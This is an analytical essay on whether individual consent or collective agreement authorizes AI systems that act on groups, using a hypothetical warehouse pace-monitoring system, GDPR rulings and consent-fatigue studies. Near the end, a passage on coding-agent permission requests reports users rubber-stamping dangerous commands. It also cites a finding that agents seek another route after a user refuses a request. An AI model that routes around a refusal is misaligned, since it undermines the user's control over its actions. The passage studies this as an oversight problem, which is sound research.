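# Individual Consent and Collective Agreement as Grounds for Deploying AI

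## What it means to authorize an AI system that acts on a group

Many AI systems make decisions about groups of people, such as a firm's workforce, the members of an online forum, or everyone who walks down a certain street. Whoever runs such a system needs the authority to do so, and there are two familiar ways to get it. The operator can ask each person for permission, as a surgeon does before an operation, or agree on terms with a body that represents them all, as an employer does with a trade union. Medical ethics and privacy law have mostly relied on individual consent, and labor law on collective agreement. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about whether the same system is authorized.

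Suppose an employer wants to install an AI system in a warehouse with 100 workers. The system sets shifts, measures each worker's pace from the handheld scanner they use on every parcel, and flags workers for discipline when the data suggest they are slow or idle. A manager then decides what to do. Most of the workers don't mind the system, but seven do.

The warehouse is invented, but real workplaces use similar software. The OECD calls it algorithmic management, which *Balanced Workforce* (2026), using the OECD's definition, describes as software, AI-enabled or not, that fully or partly automates managerial tasks. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, reports that an algorithm sets the pace target, or "rate", that Amazon workers in Britain have to meet. Amazon is also testing a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and picks out workers to move to busier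 areas, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarizes Business Insider's reporting. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours a year, but Amazon disputes the figure and says that managers stay in charge.

### Three ways of acting on a group

The simplest way for a system to act on a group is to apply one setting to everybody, as a shift schedule does. Suppose that 20 of the 100 workers must work nights in any given week and that the software rotates the duty evenly, so that each person works nights for a little over ten weeks a year. If ten people are then exempted, the other ninety each work nights for about eleven and a half weeks, though nobody has asked them. Bláfoss, Andersen and colleagues, at Denmark's National Research Centre for the Working Environment, studied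 warehouse workers who take their lifting instructions from an algorithm through a headset. They found that this way of managing spreads the lifting unevenly and raises the risk of low-back pain for some. When the software spares one worker a lift, another presumably has to do it.

A system can also use some people's data to judge others. If the employer sets the pace target at the average of all recorded speeds, fast workers who willingly share their figures raise the target for slow workers who would rather share nothing. Sometimes a system judges the group as a whole. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) describes internal documents, based on 2024 data, in which Amazon gave entire warehouses a "Labor Continuity Score" between 100 and 900. In these documents, Amazon gave low scores to sites where it expected trouble from organizing, and noted what workers at each site were complaining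 about. A site's score covers everyone who works there, including someone who started last week and has complained about nothing.

Some AI systems change conditions that people share, such as which jobs exist, how much colleagues talk, and what tone a forum has. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs under workplace AI, people whose software had taken over coordination described having fewer reasons and fewer chances to talk to managers or to each other. A worker with a personal exemption could get her instructions from a person, but she would still work in a place where people talked less. One worker's pay and hours can also depend on other workers. In a field study on the London School of Economics blog, researchers described a warehouse where the shift ended only when the workers had moved a set volume of goods, so each worker's finishing time depended on everyone else's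 speed, and eight hours could stretch to ten or eleven.

### Separable uses

A use of AI is separable if the operator can switch it off for one person without changing it for the others. For example, a translation feature on the screen of a worker's scanner is separable because one worker can turn it off without affecting anyone else. Separability matters because asking each person for permission means letting each person switch the AI off for themselves, which is impossible for some uses.

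Of the warehouse system's three jobs, only the schedule is clearly either separable or inseparable. Whether the other two are separable depends on how the employer builds them.

| Function | Design | Separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | One schedule covers all 100 workers | No |
| Pace record | The scanner logs one worker's speed | Yes |
| Pace target | A fixed number of parcels an hour | Yes |
| Pace target | The average of everyone's recorded speed | No |
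| Discipline flag | Any scanner idle for more than ten minutes | Yes |
| Discipline flag | The five slowest workers each week | No |

If the software flags the five slowest workers for discipline and the employer exempts one of them, the sixth-slowest is flagged instead. With a fixed threshold, exempting one worker doesn't cause another to be flagged, though the two systems look alike to workers. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* explains that Amazon's French warehouses used a fixed threshold, which flagged scanners idle for more than ten minutes.

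Separability also comes in degrees. If one worker who is 20 percent faster than average withdraws her data, the average-based target falls by about 0.2 percent, which nobody would notice. If thirty such workers withdraw, it falls by almost 9 percent. A use can therefore be separable in practice when one person withdraws but not when many do. The employer also has some power over which kind of permission makes sense, because it picks the design. It can often make a function separable if it will bear the cost, so an employer that says "we can't exempt anyone" should be asked how the system works.

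### Legitimacy, and what it is not

Legitimacy is the standing to impose a system on people. It is easy to confuse with legality, benefit or popularity.

The French case shows how authorization differs from legality. EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the EU's data protection board, describes how each warehouse worker carried a scanner that documented tasks in real time. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's logistics company €32 million, partly because it judged three measures drawn from the scanners unlawful, including one that flagged idle time. Two years later, PPC Land reports, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found all three lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, though it still found it unlawful to keep every indicator for 31 days without justification. The court accepted that the three measures served a "legitimate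 interest", which in EU data protection law is a ground for processing someone's data without asking for consent. Neither decision depended on whether the workers had agreed to the measures, so someone who thought in 2023 that they should have had a say has no reason to change her mind because of the court's judgment.

The standard source on the difference between legitimacy and benefit is an essay about states, Simmons's *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). For Simmons, justifying an institution means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and that people have good reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Legitimacy, by contrast, is a particular state's right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply, and it has to come from what has actually happened between that state and those people. For John Locke, whose approach Simmons defends, it comes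 from their consent. Simmons compares the state to a business, which may be efficient, generous and exemplary toward its willing customers without acquiring "a right to have you as a client".

Suppose the warehouse employer is right that the system shares out night shifts more fairly and reduces injuries. Those benefits help justify using the system, but the seven objectors can accept that they are real and still ask who gave the employer the right to impose it on them.

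Many philosophers reject the separation. Simmons calls their approach Kantian and counts John Rawls and Thomas Nagel among its proponents. Roughly, they hold that power is legitimate if the people under it could reasonably be expected to accept it, so legitimacy depends mainly on the arrangement's good qualities and nobody has to have actually agreed. Simmons replies that what someone ought to choose and what she did choose have different moral force, and that the Kantians rely on the appeal of choice without requiring anyone to choose. This reply seems stronger for workplaces than for states, because an employer can ask 100 people for their agreement within days, whereas a state could never get every citizen's.

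Popularity fails as a test for a different reason. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe it is. Simmons objects that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination, and that the belief is a fact about the subjects, not the government. A staff survey that finds support for an AI system has the same defect. Nor does unpopularity show that a firm lacks the authority to use a system. Amazon managers kept overriding an AI staffing system, and some asked their superiors to shut its controls off, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026), another account of Business Insider's reporting. They thought that the system missed urgency and ignored differences between workers. Amazon replied that these were the experiences of a few managers, and it reportedly plans tighter limits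 on overrides. The system was unpopular with those managers and may also have worked badly, but a firm probably has the standing to tell its own managers how to plan staffing.

### A relation between those who decide and those decided about

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that scholars of automated decision systems, meaning software that wholly or partly makes decisions about people, have often failed to keep these distinctions clear. It defines legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers, who hold power through the system, and decision subjects, on whom they use it. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, it separates who may exercise a power from how they exercise it and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how power is exercised. In the paper's example, a friend is hopeless with money and you would invest it better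 than he does, but you are still not entitled to run his finances.

Similar ideas appear in work on government and public services. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy in public agencies as necessary but not sufficient. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) describes a system that allocates resources without discrimination, but toward a goal the affected community had no say in. That paper's notion of legitimacy is broader, though, and includes responsiveness to the people affected and accountability to professional norms, which Stone and Mittelstadt would classify under "how".

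If legitimacy is a relation, it matters who the parties are. The warehouse has at least two decision-makers, the employer and the vendor whose engineers decided what counts as slow. Stone and Mittelstadt make this point with COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for pretrial detention. When judges began to use it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that only the state had held before.

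The employer can reasonably reply that the workers took the job, and that the job includes being managed. Stone and Mittelstadt accept a version of this. In their view, a company that already has the power to hire and fire under democratically made laws needs fresh authorization for new software only when a new party gains power or the power itself changes. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects even that requirement. He argues that AI enters systems that are already coercive and does not make the coercion more pervasive. In the warehouse, the employer has always set shifts, so software that does only what the planner used to do may need no new permission. A supervisor could always tell off a slow worker, but no supervisor could time every scan by 100 people on every shift, so the ability to do that looks like a new power.

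Simmons's account of state legitimacy is harder to apply to software when a use can't be separated person by person. On his view, a state can be fully legitimate toward one person and not at all toward her neighbor, since each has a different history with it. An employer can follow this view with pace records by keeping them for the 93 people who agree and not for the seven who refuse, but a shared schedule has to cover all 100. Simmons holds that if an enterprise cannot survive the mere non-participation of the unwilling, that is an argument that it has no right to force them. Stone and Mittelstadt, who argue for democratic authorization, object instead to some people deciding for others, since living with other people limits everyone's freedom anyway. Equal influence over the decision removes that objection, so a fair vote can bind the seven who lose it. Much of the dispute between asking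 individuals and negotiating with groups depends on whether one objects more to forcing the unwilling or to unequal influence over the decision.

### Kinds of permission, and uses beyond permission

Four terms need fixing, because people use them loosely and sometimes to their own advantage.

Individual consent is one person's informed, voluntary and revocable permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a warehouse worker may agree to let her scanner log her speed, and may later withdraw her consent.

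Collective authorization is any procedure by which a group, or a body acting for it, permits something for all its members. For example, when the 100 workers vote on the shift software, the result also applies to those who voted against it.

A collective agreement is collective authorization reached by bargaining, with enforceable terms that bind both sides. For example, the workers' union accepts pace measurement, and in return the employer promises never to discipline anyone based on a flag alone. Hollywood's screenwriters got similar terms in 2023. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts that their agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI.

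Consultation means asking a group for its views while remaining free to ignore them. For example, an employer might hold a meeting, take notes and then install the system as planned. Consultation can improve a system a good deal, but it doesn't authorize one, because the system would have gone ahead even if the group had said no.

A third position is that the law should settle some uses of AI regardless of what anyone agrees to. Suppose the warehouse system also predicted which workers were likely to join a union. Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026) reports that the British union GMB has accused Amazon of spying on workers with "Orwellian" AI tools, after a court case in Canada revealed a document about one called Atlas. Individual consent is a poor safeguard here, because workers who consent help the employer identify those who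 refuse. Collective agreement is hardly better, because the tool could weaken the union that would have to make the agreement.

The consent tradition has room for such limits. Simmons reads Locke as holding that people cannot bind themselves by consenting to immoral arrangements, so an arrangement must be justifiable before anyone's agreement to it can count. The public's own stake is a second ground for limits. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that anti-discrimination law and similar rules make private employers, lenders and landlords agents of the public for certain purposes. If so, an employer owes some of its duties to the public, and neither a worker nor a union can release it from those. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) sets the strictest limit, for government decisions. It argues that when fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible consequences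 are at stake, a decision is legitimate only if the chain of authority ends in a human being rather than an algorithm. It is debatable whether firing a warehouse worker belongs in that category.

In a democracy, a legislature usually still has to write the limits, so the third position could be seen as collective authorization by a much larger group. Stone and Mittelstadt come close to this view. They want existing legislatures and regulators to set the bounds within which experts design and run the systems, and they add that many uses should be abolished. But some defenders of limits think that predicting who will unionize would be wrong even if parliament voted to allow it. For them, repealing the limit would make the practice legal without giving the employer any more standing to do it.

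## What individual consent does and when it counts

A surgeon who cuts someone open commits an assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation. Her agreement doesn't change the cut, the pain or the risk, but it means that the surgeon doesn't wrong her. Philosophers call consent a normative power because a person who consents suspends a duty that someone else owes her. In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) want software agents to keep track of what people have permitted. They define consent, roughly, as an act that lets someone infringe, for a stated purpose and on certain conditions, a norm protecting what belongs to another person, such as her body, her goods or her knowledge. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent sets duties aside only in limited and specific ways. For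 example, a patient who agrees to an operation on her left knee hasn't agreed to one on her right knee.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind, an act of communication, or both. Apeiron and colleagues say it is both, and that someone who gave consent by an act can take it back only by an act. In an example they borrow, a parent lets a child drive the car and then falls asleep, and the permission still holds even though the parent is no longer thinking about it. On this view, a warehouse worker who ticked a box agreeing to have her pace recorded, and who now regrets it but hasn't said so, still counts as consenting. It therefore matters how easily she can say she has changed her mind.

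### Five conditions

Consent counts only under certain conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a version of each. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or another clear affirmative action. Silence is not an affirmative action, so people must opt in. Article 7 adds rules on proof, withdrawal and pressure.

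| Condition | What the person needs | Where the GDPR covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The ability to judge the request | Article 8, on children's use of online services |
| Information | An understanding of what she is agreeing to | Article 4(11), "informed" |
| Voluntariness | The freedom to refuse | Article 4(11), "freely given"; Article 7(4), on tying a service to consent |
| Specificity | A definite purpose to agree to | Article 4(11), "specific" |
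| Revocability | A way to change her mind | Article 7(3), which makes withdrawing as easy as consenting |

Consent is hard to make specific enough. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), points out that someone can consent to one thing without consenting to what follows from it. At Alder Hey, an English hospital, some parents had agreed to let doctors remove tissue from their children's bodies, but later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Although organs consist of tissue, O'Neill thinks the parents were right. Longer forms don't solve the problem, because there is always more detail to add, and too much overwhelms people. Too many requests also overwhelm people, which is called consent fatigue. O'Neill would instead give people a limited amount of accurate information, easy access to more, and an easy way to withdraw consent.

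AI makes two of the conditions harder to meet. Apeiron and colleagues mention a shopper whose recommendation system infers from her purchases that she is pregnant and starts suggesting pregnancy products. She had agreed to shopping recommendations, but not to that inference. Hugging Face's *I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) describes a voice actor who agrees to record an audiobook, after which a company could train a model on the actor's voice and use it to endorse a politician. The article also argues that withdrawing consent after training may mean little, since removing one person's influence from a model is difficult and may be impossible. If a warehouse worker withdraws, her employer can delete her pace record, but that doesn't undo the training if the vendor has already trained a model on a year of her scans.

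### The argument for opt-in

The best case for asking each person separately has four steps.

1. A use of AI does not wrong a person who validly consents to it.
2. A system that its operator uses only on consenting people affects only those people.
3. So a system that its operator uses only on consenting people wrongs no one.
4. No majority, and no agent acting for a group, can supply the consent that a dissenter withholds.

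If all this is right, the employer may record the pace of the 93 workers who agree, and no vote or union deal entitles it to record the seven who refuse. The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require a theory of majority rule or representation, and because it lets willing people have the system while leaving the others alone.

The main difficulties with individual consent concern different steps of the argument. Consent fatigue makes step 1 apply less often, because someone who clicks yes without reading has hardly given valid consent. Data spillover and inseparable uses count against step 2, since they let a system affect people who never agreed. AI that monitors the public raises the same problem on a larger scale. Holdouts are a reason to doubt step 4, because they show the drawbacks of giving every dissenter a veto. Decisions by unions, works councils, community bodies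 in research and voters on online platforms challenge step 4 directly, since they are meant to bind even members who said no. Cases where representatives fail their members make step 4 more plausible.

Step 1 is close to an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who is willing"). It can look true by definition if "valid" consent just means consent that cancels the wrong. Critics can still argue that people who depend on whoever is asking rarely give valid consent, or that some uses stay wrong even when the consent is valid.

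### Hume's passenger and the warehouse worker

Locke's theory bases government on consent, but hardly anyone has expressly agreed to be governed. One answer is that people agree tacitly by staying in the country. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that, by that reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the master's rule by remaining aboard, though he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her". He also doubted that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave his country.

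The passenger's staying isn't consent, because he would stay whether or not he accepted the master's authority, and because his only alternative is death. The second reason can't be enough on its own to invalidate consent. A patient with a burst appendix may also die if she refuses surgery, and doctors rightly treat her agreement as valid. One plausible difference is that a surgeon whose patient refuses leaves her no worse off than if he had never asked, whereas an employer who wants workers to agree to pace recording and cuts the shifts of those who refuse does make them worse off.

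Employers can object that workers, unlike the passenger, knowingly chose to be there. That difference matters most for someone who takes a job knowing that software will time her. But employers introduce many systems after workers are hired, and by O'Neill's reasoning about tissue and organs, a worker who agreed to be managed did not thereby agree to software that times every scan. If she comes to work the next morning, that is weak evidence that she accepts the software, because she would probably come anyway to pay the rent.

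European regulators take a similar view of employment. WP29, the working party of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on their employer. It counted freelancers as employees for this purpose, and said that employers would need another legal ground except in unusual situations. In guidelines from 2020, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2020) reproduces in part, the EDPB added that any inappropriate pressure that keeps a person from exercising free will makes consent invalid. According to the Czech site danovky.cz, the board reasoned that employers can hardly prove that workers agreed without fear of repercussions. Article 7 puts the burden of showing consent on whoever relies on it, so a worker doesn't have to show that anyone threatened her.

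Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, a passage that explains how to read the law's articles, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person giving it and the organization handling their data, particularly if that organization is a public authority. The recital also presumes that consent is not freely given if a company requires it for a service that could be provided without it.

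### Facial recognition in a Swedish school

A case from Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tests this doctrine well because the school took care to obtain consent. Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the ruling by Sweden's data protection authority, describes how the school took attendance by facial recognition for three weeks. A camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered the classroom, and software compared the pictures with images on file. The school kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cabinet. The pupils' guardians gave explicit consent. Anyone who didn't want to take part could have their attendance taken the usual way, and the school told pupils they could withdraw at any time. The local school board said that ordinary attendance checks took ten minutes a lesson and that facial recognition would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

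Datainspektionen held that the consent was invalid, reasoning that free agreement depends on a person's relationship with the party asking as well as on her options. Pupils depend on a school for their grades and student aid, and so for their chances of work or further study. The regulator cited a government inquiry's view that consent can be suitable for school photographs, but it said attendance checks were different because they are a legal duty of the school, matter a good deal to the pupil, and are a one-sided form of control. It fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), its first fine ever, according to the Swedish DPA's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). "We have a clear consent," a representative of the local side maintained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition Technology Creates a Fine Mess in Sweden*.

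The school board's argument had some merit. A pupil who refused got the same attendance check as before, so there was no formal penalty for refusing, and the ruling contains no report of anyone feeling pressured. Datainspektionen inferred from the families' relationship with the school that their consent wasn't freely given. That makes sense as a rule for regulators, who can't examine the motives of 22 families, and a parent may reasonably wonder whether a teacher will hold a refusal against her child. But the relationship is much weaker evidence that these particular families didn't mean what they said, and the rule also overrides parents who were sincerely willing.

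### AI exam monitoring in Spain

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2025. The Valencian International University monitored online exams with software that, according to Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams*, used AI to continuously analyze students' faces and verify their identities. It also recorded their screens, and a second camera scanned the room for other people and forbidden materials. The university said it pseudonymized the data and quickly deleted it, but conceded that the risk to students' rights was high.

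The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, found the students' consent invalid because the university had given them no "real and effective alternative". The facial recognition software was the only way to sit an online exam, according to *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026) by ANECA, Spain's university quality agency. The AEPD imposed fines of €300,000 and €350,000, so the total is €650,000, as in MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025), not the €750,000 in ANECA's headline. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case under *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025) and classifies it as a realized harm partly because the university lacked valid consent.

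Both regulators rejected students' consent, but the Spanish reasoning is narrower. The Swedish regulator rejected it even though pupils had an alternative, while the Spanish students had none. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the AEPD had allowed facial recognition in online exams in an earlier ruling if students could choose to sit them in person, though it revised its criteria in November 2023. More recently, the agency has become more open to consent again. The law firm ECIJA (2025) noted with surprise that an AEPD report had clearly treated consent as a possible legal basis for biometric access control for the first time.

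If a real alternative is enough to make consent valid, the employer in the warehouse can give the seven objectors scanners that keep no pace record and rely on the consent of the other 93. Under Datainspektionen's reasoning, it probably can't rely on that consent, because all 100 workers depend on the employer for their income and measuring their pace is a one-sided form of control. The Swedish approach seems better suited to discipline and pay, where workers have most reason to fear the consequences of refusing, but it would be excessive for a translation feature on the scanner.

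Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, from December 2026, describes schools around the world introducing facial recognition, emotion recognition and generative AI, often on the basis of some attempt to get parents' consent.

### When valid consent is not enough

Airline passengers depend on an airport much less than workers depend on an employer. Aena, which runs Spain's airports, relied on passengers' consent when it offered them biometric boarding. The AEPD accepted that consent gave Aena a lawful ground, PPC Land reports, but held that an operator must still assess the risks first. It fined Aena €10,043,002 for failing to do so, its largest fine of the year according to the AEPD's *Memoria anual 2025*. The agency also found the scans disproportionate because less intrusive methods could do the same job (TodoAlicante, 2025). Datainspektionen had made the same point about proportionality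 in Skellefteå, where a teacher could take attendance without scanning anyone's face. Aena (2025) disputes the AEPD's decision on substance and procedure and says it will challenge it in court.

A defender of step 1 can reconcile it with the finding about risk assessment. An operator that hasn't studied the risks can't tell passengers what they are, so their consent was less informed than it seemed. The finding about proportionality is harder to reconcile with step 1. A passenger may know that a boarding pass would be enough and still prefer facial recognition, and it is hard to see how the airport wrongs her by letting her use it.

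O'Neill gives more examples of acts that seem wrong despite consent, including surgery with no medical purpose and needlessly risky treatment. She describes informed consent as one tip of an "ethical iceberg". The best reply is probably that a surgeon who operates for no medical reason acts wrongly but doesn't wrong the patient who asked for the operation. He may be breaking a duty to his profession or to the public. That reply saves step 1 but weakens the whole argument for opt-in, because an operator could then be wrong to use a system even if it wrongs none of the people who agreed to it.

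### What a refusal still protects

Asking for consent is still useful. Pressure from an employer makes workers more likely to say yes, so a yes may be weak evidence that they agree, but a worker who says no despite the pressure almost certainly means it.

Suppose that 20 of the 93 warehouse workers who agreed to pace recording did so out of fear. Counting the seven who refused, 27 workers object and 73 are sincerely willing. If the employer asks everyone and respects the answers, it spares only the seven who refused. If it installs the system without asking, it spares none. A legal ban would spare all 27, but it would also stop the employer from recording the 73 who don't mind. So imperfect consent protects some objectors, but fewer than a ban would.

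Once European regulators decide that workers can't consent freely, employers turn to other legal grounds, such as the "legitimate interest" that the French court accepted in Amazon's case. A worker can object to processing justified this way, but she can't veto it. Guidance meant to protect workers from meaningless consent can therefore leave the seven objectors with less power than a flawed opt-in would have given them. A better rule might require the employer both to have an independent justification and to exempt anyone who refuses, at least where the use is separable.

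O'Neill's account of consent supports something like this. She thinks consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them, not because it expresses autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as independent ones. People who can get more information on request and withdraw whenever they like in effect have a veto. How much they lose by using it varies. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't get the surgery, whereas a research subject who refuses only misses the study.

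Refusing can have much worse consequences in a workplace, where the employer can see which seven workers refused. A promise not to retaliate helps only if someone can enforce it, which is hard for one worker alone. The seven refusals also don't protect the 20 workers who agreed out of fear.

### Measures that must be the same for everyone

Even workers who can refuse without fear can't each choose their own version of something that has to be the same for everyone. O'Neill makes this argument about public health. A water company can't adjust water purity to each household's choice, and no government can ask every resident to consent to food safety rules or a quarantine. If each person had a veto, such measures would go ahead only if everybody agreed, which would never happen in a large population. O'Neill concludes that informed consent is useless for choosing them. Hardly anyone thinks people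 are wronged by clean water rules they dislike, so individual consent can't be necessary for every legitimate measure.

Vaccination is an in-between case. Britain lets parents refuse it, and O'Neill observes that some did so at little risk because other people's vaccinated children protected theirs. As vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella fell, that protection weakened. Individual consent was workable in that doctors could ask each parent and respect the answer, but enough refusals could defeat the purpose of the policy.

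Steps 1 to 3 don't cover uniform measures, which can't be applied only to people who consent. These measures also challenge step 4, because somebody evidently has the authority to set a water standard over a resident's objection, and that authority didn't come from her consent. Defenders of opt-in can answer that it comes from the need to protect people from serious harm, not from a majority consenting on her behalf. This answer is reasonable for quarantine, but it does little to justify an employer's use of shift software that mainly saves money.

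Everyone supplied by the same water main has to get the same water, but an AI system at work may be uniform only because it was designed that way. Under O'Neill's argument, the employer need not ask each worker for consent only if no affordable design would let objectors opt out. Even then, the employer needs permission from another source. The shift schedule may well meet this condition, but the average-based pace target does not.

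## Consent fatigue: when people are asked too often

An operator that can ask each person separately may still ask so often that people pay less attention and their answers mean less. Most people know this consent fatigue from cookie banners. Websites use these banners to ask whether they may store cookies, small files that let companies recognize visitors and often track them. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 76 percent said the banners annoyed them.

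Critics of consent often confuse fatigue with manipulation and resignation. A design is manipulative when it steers the answer, for example by putting a bright "accept" button next to a gray "reject" link. Resignation is the belief that refusing changes nothing.

Fatigue, manipulation and resignation each weaken a different condition of consent. Fatigue weakens the information condition, because a tired worker who taps yes without reading doesn't know what she has agreed to. Manipulation weakens voluntariness, because someone else has pushed the worker toward her answer, even if she read every word. Resignation weakens revocability, because a worker who thinks her employer will record her pace whatever she says has no reason to take back a yes. Like Hume's passenger, she may not have consented at all, since she would have said yes whether or not she accepted the recording.

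Consent fatigue and misleading design need different remedies. Sending fewer requests doesn't correct a misleading design, and an honest design does little for someone facing her fortieth request of the day.

### Policies, absurd terms and banners

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor calculated how long Americans would spend reading privacy policies if they did so as consent assumes. They collected the policies of 75 popular websites and found that a typical one was about 2,500 words long and took ten minutes to read. They estimated from audience data that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year (range 181 to 304). They valued this time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, when all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

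McDonald and Cranor extrapolated the number of sites from monthly figures, and they concede that someone who worries only about her credit card could skip many of the policies. But even a tenth of their estimate would be 24 hours a year. Their calculation shows that informed consent to everything is impractical, but not that people pay less attention as requests pile up.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch studied whether people read the terms they accept online. They told 543 undergraduates that their university was working with a new social network, the fictitious NameDrop, and wanted them to evaluate it before its launch (CIO, *Goodbye, firstborn children*). The terms said that users would "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network (quoted in Sovern, *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*) and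 that NameDrop might share data with the National Security Agency (WTOP, *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices*, 2016). Nearly everyone joined. On average, the students spent 51 seconds on terms that take at least fifteen minutes to read.

This is good evidence that people don't read terms, but weaker evidence of fatigue, because Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch didn't vary the number of requests. A student could also reasonably assume that her university had checked the site and that no court would take her child. The National Security Agency clause is better evidence because a real company might include it.

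Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, came closer to separating the three problems. They tested different cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. They didn't ask the visitors to consent to the study, partly because they expected most of them to ignore the request. In one comparison, visitors could choose among categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing. Some saw empty boxes, and others saw boxes already ticked. The researchers then compared their results with data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites.

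| Boxes at the start | Accepted all, German shopping site | Accepted all, Cookiebot's 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |
| Ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |

These percentages leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner. Because the researchers showed the banners in rotation, the groups on the shopping site presumably had similar preferences, so the design must explain most of the gap. Inattention probably contributed, since a pre-ticked box mainly affects people who submit whatever is on the screen. For the same reason, 0.16 percent is a poor estimate of how many visitors would have accepted the cookies if they had thought about it.

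Utz and colleagues also surveyed 110 visitors. Of the 61 who had clicked on the banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them and 13 said it was out of habit. When asked what happens if they decline, 28 of 94 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected the site to behave as though they had accepted. One wrote, "Nothing, of course." Those 12 answers are fairly clear cases of resignation, though very few of the visitors invited to the survey took part, and those who did may not be typical.

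Later researchers found it hard to measure manipulation because their participants were already used to banners. In the first experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025, first released in 2021), most participants agreed to every request whether or not its design steered them. That could mean that manipulation hardly matters, or that people had learned to click yes after years of banners. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a survey of the field that warns of both this habit and small samples. Website owners evidently think steering works. *Senseful Consense* cites an analysis of Germany's 500 most popular websites, in which 86 percent of the banners with a "reject" option used visual nudges toward accepting.

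### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software provide more direct evidence on fatigue. They run commands and change files on a user's computer, and many ask permission before each risky step, so one person may answer hundreds of requests in a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when asked about something larger.

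Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is some of the best evidence that repetition itself wears down attention, though part of it may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth request. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving carelessly. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of the requests with automatic checks, which let its product work unattended for longer.

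*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, their approval rate for code by one agent, Copilot, rose by 9.1 percentage points. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates for most of the agents rose by similar amounts. This suggests that the reviewers had changed, although the agents may also have improved together. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. It also notes that when a user refuses a request, the agent will look for another way to do the task, which may be another reason users become resigned.

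*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that users' approval played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of requests they would otherwise have to answer. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so it would have been uninformative even if requests were rare.

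These findings apply only partly to the warehouse. People who use a coding agent want it to finish the job, whereas most workers didn't ask anyone to measure their pace. What tired people do also depends on what happens if they don't answer. A coding agent usually waits for permission, so a tired user says yes to get on with her work. If a worker's scanner won't start until she answers a question about pace recording, she will probably do the same. If the scanner works anyway and silence means no, the employer loses some participants to fatigue, but no worker is recorded just because she was too tired to object.

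### 4,800 decisions in a warehouse

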